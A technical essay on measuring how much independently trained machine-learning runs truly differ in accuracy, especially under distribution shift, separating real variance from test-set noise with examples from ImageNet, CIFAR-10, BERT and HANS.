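After four passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, Jordan's runs had an estimated distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.52 points, against a baseline of 0.22. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.74, and accuracies on the two halves of the test set were indeed strongly correlated. After 64 passes, the distribution-wise standard deviation was only 0.033 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.025. The run that scored best on the first half did not beat the average on the second.

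The top quarter of these runs kept a lead of 0.02 points on the second half. With a standard deviation of 0.033, the expected lead would be less than 0.01, so the two results agree only roughly.

Dividing the estimate of σ² by the test-set variance gives the share of the variance that reflects real differences. Psychologists have used this ratio, called Kuder–Richardson formula 20, to judge exams since 1937, with students in place of runs and questions in place of examples. By convention, an exam with a value above 0.8 is good, and the CIFAR-10 test set has a value of 0.05 when used to rank fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

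The split-half test needs many runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applied it to ten seeds per dataset, with 50 inputs in each half. With ten runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.963 on handwritten digits is well above this threshold, but the 0.455 on images of Martian frost could be chance.

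### A thousand ImageNet classifiers

The most direct measurement under distribution shift is Jordan's experiment with 1,000 ResNet-18s, which are small, widely used image classifiers. All were trained from scratch on ImageNet with identical settings, and Jordan applied the estimator to their results on five test sets. The ordinary validation set and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs intended to match it, represent the training distribution. The other three are shifted. ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual settings, ImageNet-R has renditions such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.

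The last column below gives the gap one would expect between the best and worst true accuracies among 50 runs, assuming a bell-shaped spread:

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation | Expected gap among 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points | 0.15 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points | 0.32 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points | 0.81 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points | 0.81 points |
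| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points | 1.16 points |

Jordan's variance estimates for the three shifted sets are at least six times the estimate for ImageNet-V2, and the estimate for drawings is 13 times as large. The networks therefore differ measurably on drawings, even though they are practically interchangeable on ordinary photographs.

The two smallest estimates are uncertain. With 1,000 runs, the test-set variance has a standard error of about 4.5%. On the validation set, where the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, this error is about half the size of the estimated distribution-wise variance, so the true distribution-wise standard deviation could be between zero and about 0.05 points. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many pictures, which gives it a chance spread of roughly a quarter of a point. Its estimate of 0.071 points is therefore also less than two standard errors from zero.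 The experiment doesn't establish that runs differ more on ImageNet-V2 than on the validation set, and the ratio of 13 is rough. The excess on the shifted sets is much clearer.

Two randomly chosen runs would differ in true accuracy on drawings by about 0.3 points on average, and by more than 0.7 points in one pair out of twenty. A user of the classifier would hardly notice such differences, but they are large enough to distort a comparison between two training methods that are half a point apart.

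Runs differ much more under other shifts. On pixelated photographs, D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 pictures can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, so nearly all of the variation must come from errors that occur together. The estimate of how much runs differ beyond chance would be about nine times as large as Jordan's for drawings.

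Jordan tested one architecture with one set of training settings and no pre-training. The results show that real variance can appear under shift even when it is almost absent in distribution, but they are a poor guide to how large that variance is in other models.

### Real variance without distribution shift

Runs can also differ in real ways without distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It has 3,668 training examples and 1,725 test examples. For BERT-base, the smaller version, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but only about 0.21 on the distribution. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. BERT-large therefore had about eight times BERT-base's test-set variance but about 100 times its distribution-wise variance.

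Researchers have recommended fine-tuning BERT many times and keeping the run with the best validation score. For BERT-base this helps very little, since the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large it selects better models. Jordan attributes this to BERT-large's unstable fine-tuning, in which accuracy can vary by more than 15 points from run to run, and cites earlier work that reduced the instability by training longer at a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the weights).

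The share of variance that is real separates these in-distribution cases into two groups:

| Setting | Test-set standard deviation | Distribution-wise standard deviation | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.118 points | 0.034 points | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
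| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Real differences were large in the two cases where training was unfinished or unstable. How close training comes to converging seems to matter more than how long it takes. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a much faster training method and reports 10,000 runs in each of six settings. Although no setting used more than 20 passes, the distribution-wise standard deviation was between 0.018 and 0.037 points, and the corresponding variance was 2% to 6% of the test-set variance. Jordan's slower method still had considerable real variance after 16 passes.

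Such changes can be hard to see in raw scores. In another of Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the estimated distribution-wise variance fivefold but raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

To tell whether the shift caused a large distribution-wise variance on a shifted test set, we therefore also need to make the same estimate on in-distribution data, as Jordan did with ImageNet. If BERT-large varied by two points on some shifted set, this could be the instability it already has on MRPC.

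### Why a shift might bring out differences

Jordan says the reason for the extra variance under shift is unknown, but points to a possible explanation by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They studied when pre-training makes a model more robust, starting with logistic regression. This simple model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if negative.

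Training by gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error on the training data fastest. For weights w, that direction is

Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)),

where the sum runs over the training examples, x is the list of an example's features, y is its class (+1 or −1) and w·x is the model's total. Every term is a multiple of a training input, so training can change the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. If every training picture is grey, for instance, the weight on colour never moves. Within the spanned directions, the training data determine a single best solution, provided that one exists, and every run arrives at it. The final weights are therefore

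a part determined by the training data + the part of the initial weights outside the training directions.

The second part has no effect on inputs like the training data, but it can change the answers to other inputs.

Suppose each input has two features. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the class 88% of the time. Training gives it a weight of about 2 in every run. The second is always 0 in the training data, so its weight stays at its random initial value u. All runs are therefore 88% accurate in distribution. In the shifted data, the second feature is always 3, so the weighted sum is 2 + 3u or −2 + 3u, depending on the first feature. If u is between −2/3 and 2/3, the first feature still decides the answer and accuracy stays at 88%. Otherwise the run gives the same answer for every input, and its accuracy drops to 50% if the classes are equally common. If u comes from a bell curve centered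 at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about half the runs end up in each group. The distribution-wise standard deviation is then zero in distribution and about 19 points under shift.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of shift. An in-support shift contains only inputs that could plausibly have come from the training distribution, but in different proportions. Suppose most training pictures of cats were taken indoors and most pictures of dogs outdoors. Reversing these proportions may greatly reduce accuracy, but the training data determine how a linear model classifies such pictures, so accuracy falls equally in every run. An out-of-support shift introduces something new, such as photographs taken at night when all the training pictures were taken by day. The initial weights can affect how the model classifies such inputs, so accuracy can differ between runs.

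Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments with neural networks fit this distinction. They compared 55 pre-trained ImageNet models with the trend among 78 models trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, no pre-trained model exceeded the trend by more than 1.8 points, but on ImageNet-Sketch, some did much better than the trend predicted. They also trained a classifier to separate the drawings that look like ImageNet pictures from those that don't, and pre-training helped more on the second group. Pre-training changes a model's initial weights, so these results suggest that initial weights matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

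This evidence is indirect because it concerns the benefit of a deliberately chosen starting point, not the spread between random ones. Jordan's ImageNet results measure that spread and agree with the theory, since real variance is small on ImageNet-V2 and larger on drawings. Jordan concludes that the theory is directly true for neural networks, but that seems too strong for several reasons.

The argument depends on the model being linear. In a network with several layers, a weight's effect depends on all the others, and training changes how the network represents even inputs that weren't in the training data. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would also gradually erase the leftover part of the initial weights in the linear model, and with it the differences between runs. But Jordan's ImageNet networks were trained with weight decay and still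 differed on drawings.

A large spread under shift doesn't require random initial weights, either. In the speech-recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues, all runs started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, yet error rates on Common Voice differed widely. Turning off dropout removed only a small part of the spread in most of their fairness measures, so the order of the data is probably the main cause, though they did not control for small nondeterministic variations in GPU computation. In the linear model, the order would make no difference once training had converged.

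A weaker claim probably survives. The training data leave a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs partly undetermined, and some random aspect of training, not always the initial weights, settles it. This is underspecification again, with a worked example of how it can arise. One result of Ginjala and colleagues fits this claim. Enlarging their training set from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the spread between seeds in their main fairness measure, while adding 500 hours of more varied recordings made the seed much less important in most of their measures. However, a separate experiment intended to distinguish the effect of variety from that of quantity was inconclusive.

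### Measurements on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have split the variation of a large language model's accuracy under distribution shift into distribution-wise variance and test-set noise, though researchers do report the total. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained language models with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied widely, even when only the initial weights changed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across runs, after averaging each run's last few saved copies. As argued above, such totals overestimate the differences in true accuracy, and may do so by a lot on a small benchmark.

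The separation that Wang makes for language models is a different one, between the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of questions.

In two recent cases the spread is so large that a rough calculation is enough. Ginjala and colleagues tested their speech models on 16,398 Common Voice recordings, and the error rates of six seeds spanned 8.57 points. For independent errors to produce that range, the error rate on a typical recording would need a standard deviation of more than 400 points between runs. The differences must therefore be mostly real, at least for recordings of this kind. A version with four times as many weights showed the same pattern with three seeds, varying by 0.06 points on in-distribution recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

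The second case is a language model that *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Independent errors on 1,000 right-or-wrong answers would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. This comparison is rough, because the benchmark's score is not quite a simple average of such answers and there are only three runs. But independent errors are also implausible because, in one of the study's models, a change of seed reduced the share of true statements correctly labeled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting results on the other kinds of statement. The model answered "unknown" instead. The drop in accuracy was real, but it came from a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

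Reveron-Fonseca fully separates the sources of variation in performance, though for very small networks and without a distribution shift. The networks control agents that search for a ball in small grid worlds and choose their actions partly at random. Reveron-Fonseca trained each type of agent with 30 seeds and tested it on 64 new maps, then repeated the test three times with the same weights. This design can distinguish differences between seeds that hold on maps in general, differences specific to the 64 maps, and luck that changes with every attempt.

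Luck during the attempts accounts for 37% of the variance between seeds in a single test for agents without memory, and 16% for agents with memory. Reveron-Fonseca counts the rest as real, but this includes differences that might disappear on other maps. Only the first component, the variance in true success rate, corresponds to distribution-wise variance. For the agents without memory, it makes up about 58% of the total, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. These agents are more like the unfinished CIFAR-10 trainings than the finished ones, because their real differences are large even on maps from the same generator as the training maps.

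The same analysis could be done on ordinary language models that have already been released. *PolyPythias* (2025) released models pre-trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Recording each model's answer to every question in a shifted benchmark would produce the table the estimator needs, although with ten runs the standard error of the test-set variance would still be nearly half its value.

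## Small shifted test sets and few training runs

Jordan's estimates for shifted data come from 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and test sets of thousands of images. Researchers more often have between 3 and 50 runs, and sometimes only a few hundred shifted examples. With so little data, estimates of the spread in accuracy between runs are uncertain, and a statistical test can easily miss real differences.

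### How precisely a few runs measure a spread

Suppose the scores of R runs are independent draws from a bell curve with variance v, and let s² be the variance computed from them. Then (R − 1)s²/v follows the chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of R − 1 and a variance of 2(R − 1). The relative standard error of s² is therefore

√(2(R − 1))/(R − 1) = √(2/(R − 1)).

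| Runs | Relative standard error of the variance | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.84 to 1.25 |

The accuracies of the three Greek-reasoning models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If such scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 28 points. Three runs were enough to show that the models really differ, but they give only a very rough estimate of how much. More test examples would not help, because even with each run's exact accuracy on the whole distribution, a variance estimated from three runs would have a relative standard error of 100%.

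These figures are too optimistic if a few runs fail badly under shift while the rest do well. If one run in ten fails this way, a set of five runs has a 59% chance of including no failed run, and the spread of its scores will then be misleadingly small.

### Dealing out the errors at random

To test whether the spread between runs exceeds chance, D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread that results from dealing out the errors at random among the runs. This is a permutation test, and it works on the table of runs and examples:

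1. Compute the standard deviation of accuracy across runs.
2. In each column, keep the number of errors but assign them to randomly chosen runs.
3. Compute the standard deviation again for the shuffled table.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables with at least as much spread as the real one.

The shuffle preserves each example's error rate but removes any tendency for errors on different examples to occur in the same runs. On average, the variance in accuracy across runs in the shuffled tables therefore exactly equals the independent-errors baseline (with the correction for a finite number of runs). The shuffled tables also show how far the variance can differ from this baseline by chance, which matters most when there are few runs.

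The earlier table of four runs and five examples is small enough to go through every shuffle. Two runs miss each of examples 1 to 4, and no run misses example 5. Two runs can be chosen from four in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 equally likely tables. In the real table, the runs make 0, 1, 3 and 4 errors. The same counts occur, in some order, in 96 of the tables, and in 6 others two runs make all the errors. No other table has as much spread, so the p-value is 102/1,296, or 0.079. Although the estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 32 points, a table this small can't rule out chance.

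For larger tables there is a formula. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more classifiers, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains. Let a_r be the number of errors run r makes, ā the mean of these numbers, and c_i the number of runs that miss example i. The statistic, which *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) writes out in full, is

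Q = R(R − 1) Σ(a_r − ā)² / Σ c_i(R − c_i).

The sum on top is n²(R − 1) times the test-set variance. The sum below is n²R(R − 1) times the independent-errors baseline, again with the correction for a finite number of runs. Hence

Q = (R − 1) × test-set variance / independent-errors baseline.

If errors are independent, Q approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For the small table, Q is 7.5 and the approximate p-value is 0.058, which is somewhat too low. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* cites a rule that the approximation needs a table of at least 24 entries, but this one has only 20.

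### How large a real difference has to be

We can also use the chi-squared distribution to calculate how large a real difference must be for a test to be likely to detect it. The table below assumes that for any two runs, one is right and the other wrong on 20% of the examples. The independent-errors baseline is then a standard deviation of 1.8 points for 300 examples and 0.32 points for 10,000. The last two columns give the distribution-wise standard deviation that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold.

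| Runs | Test-set variance needed for p < 0.05, as a multiple of the baseline | Detectable with 300 examples | Detectable with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.0 points | 0.35 points |
| 50 | 1.35 | 1.5 points | 0.25 points |

Going from 3 runs to 10 helps a great deal. Beyond 10, new test examples often help more than new runs for detecting whether the runs differ at all. Using four times as many examples halves the smallest detectable difference, while getting the same improvement by adding runs would take about 65 runs in total. Measuring how large the difference is, however, requires more runs.

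### ObjectNet and the wrong baseline

D'Amour and colleagues applied their permutation test to two groups of ImageNet classifiers. One consists of 50 ResNet-50s trained from scratch with different seeds. The other consists of 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger model with pre-training on 300 million images. These are the p-values:

| | ImageNet validation set | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 0.203 | 0.002 |
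| 30 BiT models | 0.474 | 0.000 (below 0.0005) |

On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50s had a mean accuracy of 25.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and according to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) these contain 18,574 images. The binomial baseline is therefore

√(0.259 × 0.741/18,574) = 0.32 percentage points.

Under the permutation test, chance would produce a spread this large about once in 500 times. Anyone using this baseline on the same data would conclude that the runs vary less than chance predicts and that there is nothing to explain.

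The same calculation implies that D'Amour and colleagues must have shuffled errors between models separately for each image, though they say only that their test distributes errors at random between the models. Shuffling across images as well as models would have erased the differences in difficulty between images. The shuffled scores would then have had a standard deviation close to the binomial 0.32, and the observed 0.2 would have had a p-value near 1, not the 0.002 they report. Their null hypothesis is therefore the independent-errors baseline.

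The p-value also allows a rough estimate of the real spread. With 50 runs, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a test-set variance about 1.7 times the baseline, so about 40% of the variance is real. That gives a distribution-wise standard deviation of roughly 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.2. The uncertainty is slightly larger than this interval suggests because the test-set standard deviation of 0.2 points is rounded. Jordan's estimate for ResNet-18s on ObjectNet, 0.179 points, is in this range. The real differences on ObjectNet are therefore well established but small.

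For BiT, a p-value below 0.0005 means the test-set variance is at least twice the baseline. However, D'Amour and colleagues mixed three initialization schemes, so these runs differed in more than the seed. Some of the real variation on ObjectNet may come from the initialization scheme, even though the models were indistinguishable on ImageNet.

### Pixelated images

The same ResNet-50s had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and the latter is far more than independent errors would produce. With 50 runs, the 95% interval for the 2.4 points is about 2.0 to 3.0, and the best and worst runs should be about 11 points apart.

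D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report a similar pattern for BiT models fine-tuned with different seeds. They also plot the ResNet-50s' accuracy under pixelation, reduced contrast, motion blur and changed brightness. A model's accuracy under one of these can be a poor predictor of its accuracy under another.

### Ten retinal classifiers and an unseen camera

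D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The standard test set had 3,712 images, and the shifted one had 287 from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the shifted set than on the standard one (z = 2.47, p = 0.007 for the difference in standard deviations).

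This p-value is evidence that the two standard deviations differ, but there was little reason to expect them to be equal, because chance errors have a larger effect on a smaller test set. Even if all ten models were equally good on both sets, their errors were independent, and the images were about equally hard, the standard deviation on the smaller set would be √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as large.

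In fact, chance alone could easily produce a z-score of this size. With ten runs, each standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 24%. If the z-test used uncertainties of about this size, a ratio of 3.6 would typically give

z = (3.6 − 1)/(0.24 × √(3.6² + 1)) ≈ 2.9,

which is more than the observed 2.47. The calculation is rough, since AUC isn't an average over single images and its chance spread also depends on how many diseased eyes each set contains. Still, the result is weak evidence that the seed matters more on the new camera. D'Amour and Heller's conclusion that performance there varied more than standard validation would lead one to expect may be right, but this test doesn't establish it.

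One could make a better comparison without new data by repeatedly drawing 287 of the 3,712 standard images, with the same share of diseased eyes as in the unseen-camera set, and computing the standard deviation of AUC across the ten models for each draw. The p-value would be the share of draws in which this standard deviation is at least as large as on the unseen-camera set.

### Four skin types and one low p-value

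D'Amour and colleagues used a similar test on models that identify skin conditions in photographs, to see whether accuracy varies more between runs for some skin types than for others. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs and left the models' answers unchanged. Each shuffled group is then a random selection of as many photographs as the real group contains, so a group's small size can't by itself produce a low p-value.

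The null hypothesis of this test is that skin type is irrelevant to the spread between runs, which differs from the null hypothesis for ObjectNet. If some runs were better than others on all skin types equally, shuffling the errors would reveal it but shuffling the labels would not. Shuffling the labels could also give a low p-value when no run is better than another. This could happen if photographs of one skin type were harder, with more per-example error rates near one half, because accuracy on them would then vary more even with independent errors.

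The p-values were 0.29 for skin type II, 0.54 for type III, 0.03 for type IV and 0.42 for type V. Taken alone, the 0.03 would pass the conventional 5% threshold. But with four independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one p-value is 0.03 or lower is

1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.11.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.12 for type IV. If D'Amour and colleagues had chosen type IV before seeing the results, the p-value of 0.03 would need no correction. Otherwise, the four tests together are compatible with chance.

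They are also compatible with a real effect. D'Amour and Heller explain that laypersons trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs, so some labels are probably wrong. Wrong labels mix the groups and make any real difference between them harder to detect. D'Amour and Heller still count the skin results as a case where the seed causes variation within subgroups while overall accuracy stays stable. Chance would also produce that pattern, because every subgroup has fewer photographs than the whole test set.

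Multiple testing is a larger problem when comparing individual runs. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* suggests following a significant Cochran's Q test with Bonferroni-corrected McNemar's tests to find which classifiers differ. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so each pair would need a p-value below about 0.001. With fifty runs, there are 1,225 pairs and the threshold drops to about 0.00004.

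### When the p-value is high

The 50 ResNet-50s had a p-value of 0.203 on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, but they could still differ slightly in accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a test with only 50 runs would probably miss small differences. Jordan's best estimate for ResNet-18s on the same images, a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.034 points, implies a test-set variance only 9% above the independent-errors baseline. If the ResNet-50s had the same relative excess, the test would detect it about 12% of the time.

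To find out whether the real spread is larger on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, one has to compare the estimates, because a low p-value on ObjectNet and a high one on ImageNet don't prove it. Working backwards from 0.203 in the same way gives a distribution-wise standard deviation of about 0.04 points on ImageNet, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.08. This overlaps slightly with the interval for ObjectNet, 0.06 to 0.2. Jordan's 1,000 runs are much better evidence for the difference.

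With fewer runs and examples, a high p-value doesn't rule out differences between models large enough to matter in practice. Suppose five runs on 300 shifted examples have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the baseline in the table above. The p-value is 0.41 and the estimated distribution-wise variance is zero, but the upper 95% confidence limit for the distribution-wise standard deviation is 3.9 points. If the true value were that high, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ in true accuracy by about 17 points.

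A high p-value is therefore not enough to show that runs are practically equal. That claim requires an upper limit on the real spread that is below a harmless level chosen in advance. If that level is 1.5 points, the upper limit for the five runs is far above it. Fifty runs with the same observed standard deviation would have an upper limit of 1.2 points, which is low enough to support the claim.

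## Test examples that succeed or fail together

Jordan's estimator assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. That assumption is doubtful in the best-known case of runs that differ under shift, in which the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues scored between 0% and 66% on 1,000 sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. These pairs all follow the same pattern, so the runs may differ in how they handle grammar in general, or only in how they handle this pattern.

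### The templates of HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to expose three shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. A model that relies on word overlap answers yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The other two shortcuts are special cases of word overlap. One applies when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as with "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The other applies when the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as with "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

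The models learn the task from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 ordinary sentence pairs. Word overlap gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can learn a separate rule about negation and still rely on word overlap otherwise. The training data therefore do little to determine how a model treats other exceptions.

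For each shortcut, HANS has five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with gaps for nouns and verbs, and a program filled the gaps to make 1,000 pairs from each, or 30,000 in total. These are the results of the 100 BERT models on the five templates where word overlap misleads:

| Template | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
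|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five together | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

On at least 19 of the other 25 templates, the standard deviation was 2 points or less.

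### Variance of single answers and covariance between them

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of such differences. They trained eight kinds of language model with ten seeds each and tested them on 15 sets of sentence pairs. They split the variance of accuracy across runs into the independent-errors baseline and the excess variance, which comes from covariances between examples, and reported the square root of each. The table gives some of their figures for BERT, in percentage points. The stress tests are altered versions of MNLI pairs, each designed to test one weakness.

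| Test set | Examples | Total | Independent errors | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Stress test, word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress test, numbers | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

For MNLI, the total variance is 1.8 times the baseline, just short of the 1.9 that ten runs need for significance at the 5% level, so the excess there may be chance. For HANS the ratio is about 230, and for the numerical stress test 130. (The covariance column shows absolute values, which hides the sign. On SNLI, another ordinary test set, the total of 0.11 is below the baseline of 0.13, so the covariance term must be negative.)

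BERT's answers to individual HANS examples are about as stable as its answers to individual MNLI examples. Multiplying the squared baseline by the number of examples gives the average variance of a single answer, which is about 0.03 for both sets. But the average covariance between two answers is roughly 90 times as large on HANS as on MNLI.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlations between predictions on pairs of examples. The correlations are uniformly low for MNLI. The plot for HANS, with examples ordered by template, shows clear blocks of high correlation, each made up of examples from one template. They note that the least stable test sets are mostly generated from rules like these templates, while scores on sets of naturally occurring sentences vary much less. They conclude that a lack of diversity in a test set leads to correlated predictions, which make its scores unstable.

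Their pair of highly correlated HANS examples is weaker evidence than the blocks. The pair's covariance, 0.278, is the largest in the set and the maximum possible with ten runs. It occurs when the same five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. Two unrelated examples that each split the runs evenly have a 1 in 252 chance of matching this way, and HANS has 450 million pairs. The two examples also come from different templates and have opposite correct answers.

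### Two readings of the same number

Zhou and colleagues' covariance term equals Jordan's estimate of the distribution-wise variance up to a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 1.00003 for HANS. Jordan's method would therefore give a distribution-wise standard deviation of 1.51 points on the same results. Jordan interprets the excess variance under shift as real differences between models, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to repetitive datasets.

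Zhou and colleagues' decomposition is exact, and covariance undoubtedly dominates it on HANS. They then argue that results on examples from one template are correlated because the examples are so alike. The blocks support this. The similarity explains why a run that fails on one swapped pair tends to fail on the others, which magnifies the effect of any disagreement between runs, but it doesn't explain why some runs fail and others succeed. All 30 templates contribute the same number of near-identical pairs, yet their standard deviations range from 0 to 18 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested ESIM, a network that predates BERT, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found answers yes to nearly every HANS pair. Its accuracy on HANS varied by only 0.15 points between seeds.

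More diverse test sets would probably give more stable scores, but partly because each type of example would count for less. If HANS had ten swapped pairs instead of 1,000, its overall score would depend less on them, but the runs would still differ just as much on swapped pairs.

Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the instability to the models as well as the datasets, and conclude that different seeds do produce models with different performance on these sets. In one experiment that supports this, they split each shifted set in two and used 80% of the examples to choose the best saved copy from each run. Compared with choosing copies by their MNLI scores, this raised accuracy on the other 20% from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical stress test and from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS. An advantage on some examples carried over to new examples made by the same rules, which would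 not happen if it came from independent errors. However, the experiment compares saved copies of the same run, so it is only indirect evidence about differences between seeds.

Jordan assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. We cannot confirm this from the data, because it depends on which distribution is of interest.

If it consists of more sentences from the same 30 templates, HANS is very nearly a random sample of 30,000 from it, and Jordan's interpretation is right. A run that gets 60% of the swapped pairs right will get about 60% of the next 1,000 right, and a run that gets 5% right will again get about 5%. Anyone whose application contains many such sentences has good reason to prefer the first run.

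Suppose instead that HANS represents English syntax in general. It is then a sample of 30 constructions that its designers picked by hand to mislead models or to serve as controls. The 1,000 pairs from one template give a precise measure of how a run handles that construction but very little information about how it handles others, so for this purpose HANS has closer to 30 observations than 30,000. Economists reason similarly about survey data. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarizes work by Abadie and colleagues this way: the need to allow for clusters depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments, and correlation within clusters is not enough to make it necessary.

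### Averaging only across clusters

The distribution-wise variance is the average covariance of errors on two independently drawn examples, so we can also estimate it for the broader population. If the templates themselves are independent draws from English syntax, then so are two sentences from different templates, but two sentences from the same template are not, because they share a construction. We can therefore average the covariances over only the pairs from different templates.

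This doesn't require going through the pairs one by one. Let there be G clusters of equal size, and let A_g be a run's accuracy on cluster g. The run's overall accuracy A is the mean of the A_g, so

Var(A) = (1/G²) [Σ Var(A_g) + Σ cov(A_g, A_h)],

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different clusters and has G(G − 1) terms. Its average term is the cross-cluster estimate:

G/(G − 1) × [Var(A) − (1/G²) Σ Var(A_g)].

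This is Jordan's estimator with clusters in place of examples. If the clusters differ in size, we have to decide whether to weight them equally or in proportion to size, which is again a decision about the population.

An invented test set has 30 templates with 1,000 sentences each. Every run gets every sentence right on 29 of the templates. On the remaining one, half of the runs get every sentence right and the other half get every sentence wrong. Overall accuracy is 100% for half of the runs and 96.7% for the others, so the standard deviation is 1.67 points, close to the figure for BERT on HANS. The independent-errors baseline is only 0.05 points, so Jordan's estimator of the distribution-wise standard deviation also gives 1.67 points.

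The cross-cluster estimate is zero because in any pair of sentences from different templates, at least one comes from a template on which all the runs agree, so the pair has no covariance. The formula also gives zero. Accuracy on the template where the runs disagree has a standard deviation of 50 points, and 50²/30² = 1.67², which cancels Var(A).

Both figures are correct for their own populations. Half of the runs will again be 3.3 points ahead on new sentences from these templates, but the data contain no evidence that the same runs would do better on other constructions.

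The zero is very uncertain, however. Suppose that one construction in 30 throughout the language divides the runs like this, and that the same half of the runs always succeeds. Their accuracies on the language as a whole then have a standard deviation of 1.67 points. But a random set of 30 constructions has a 74% chance of including at most one that divides the runs, which makes the cross-cluster estimate zero. If the set includes two, the estimate is 2.4 points. Adding sentences to the existing templates would not make the estimate more reliable; that requires more templates.

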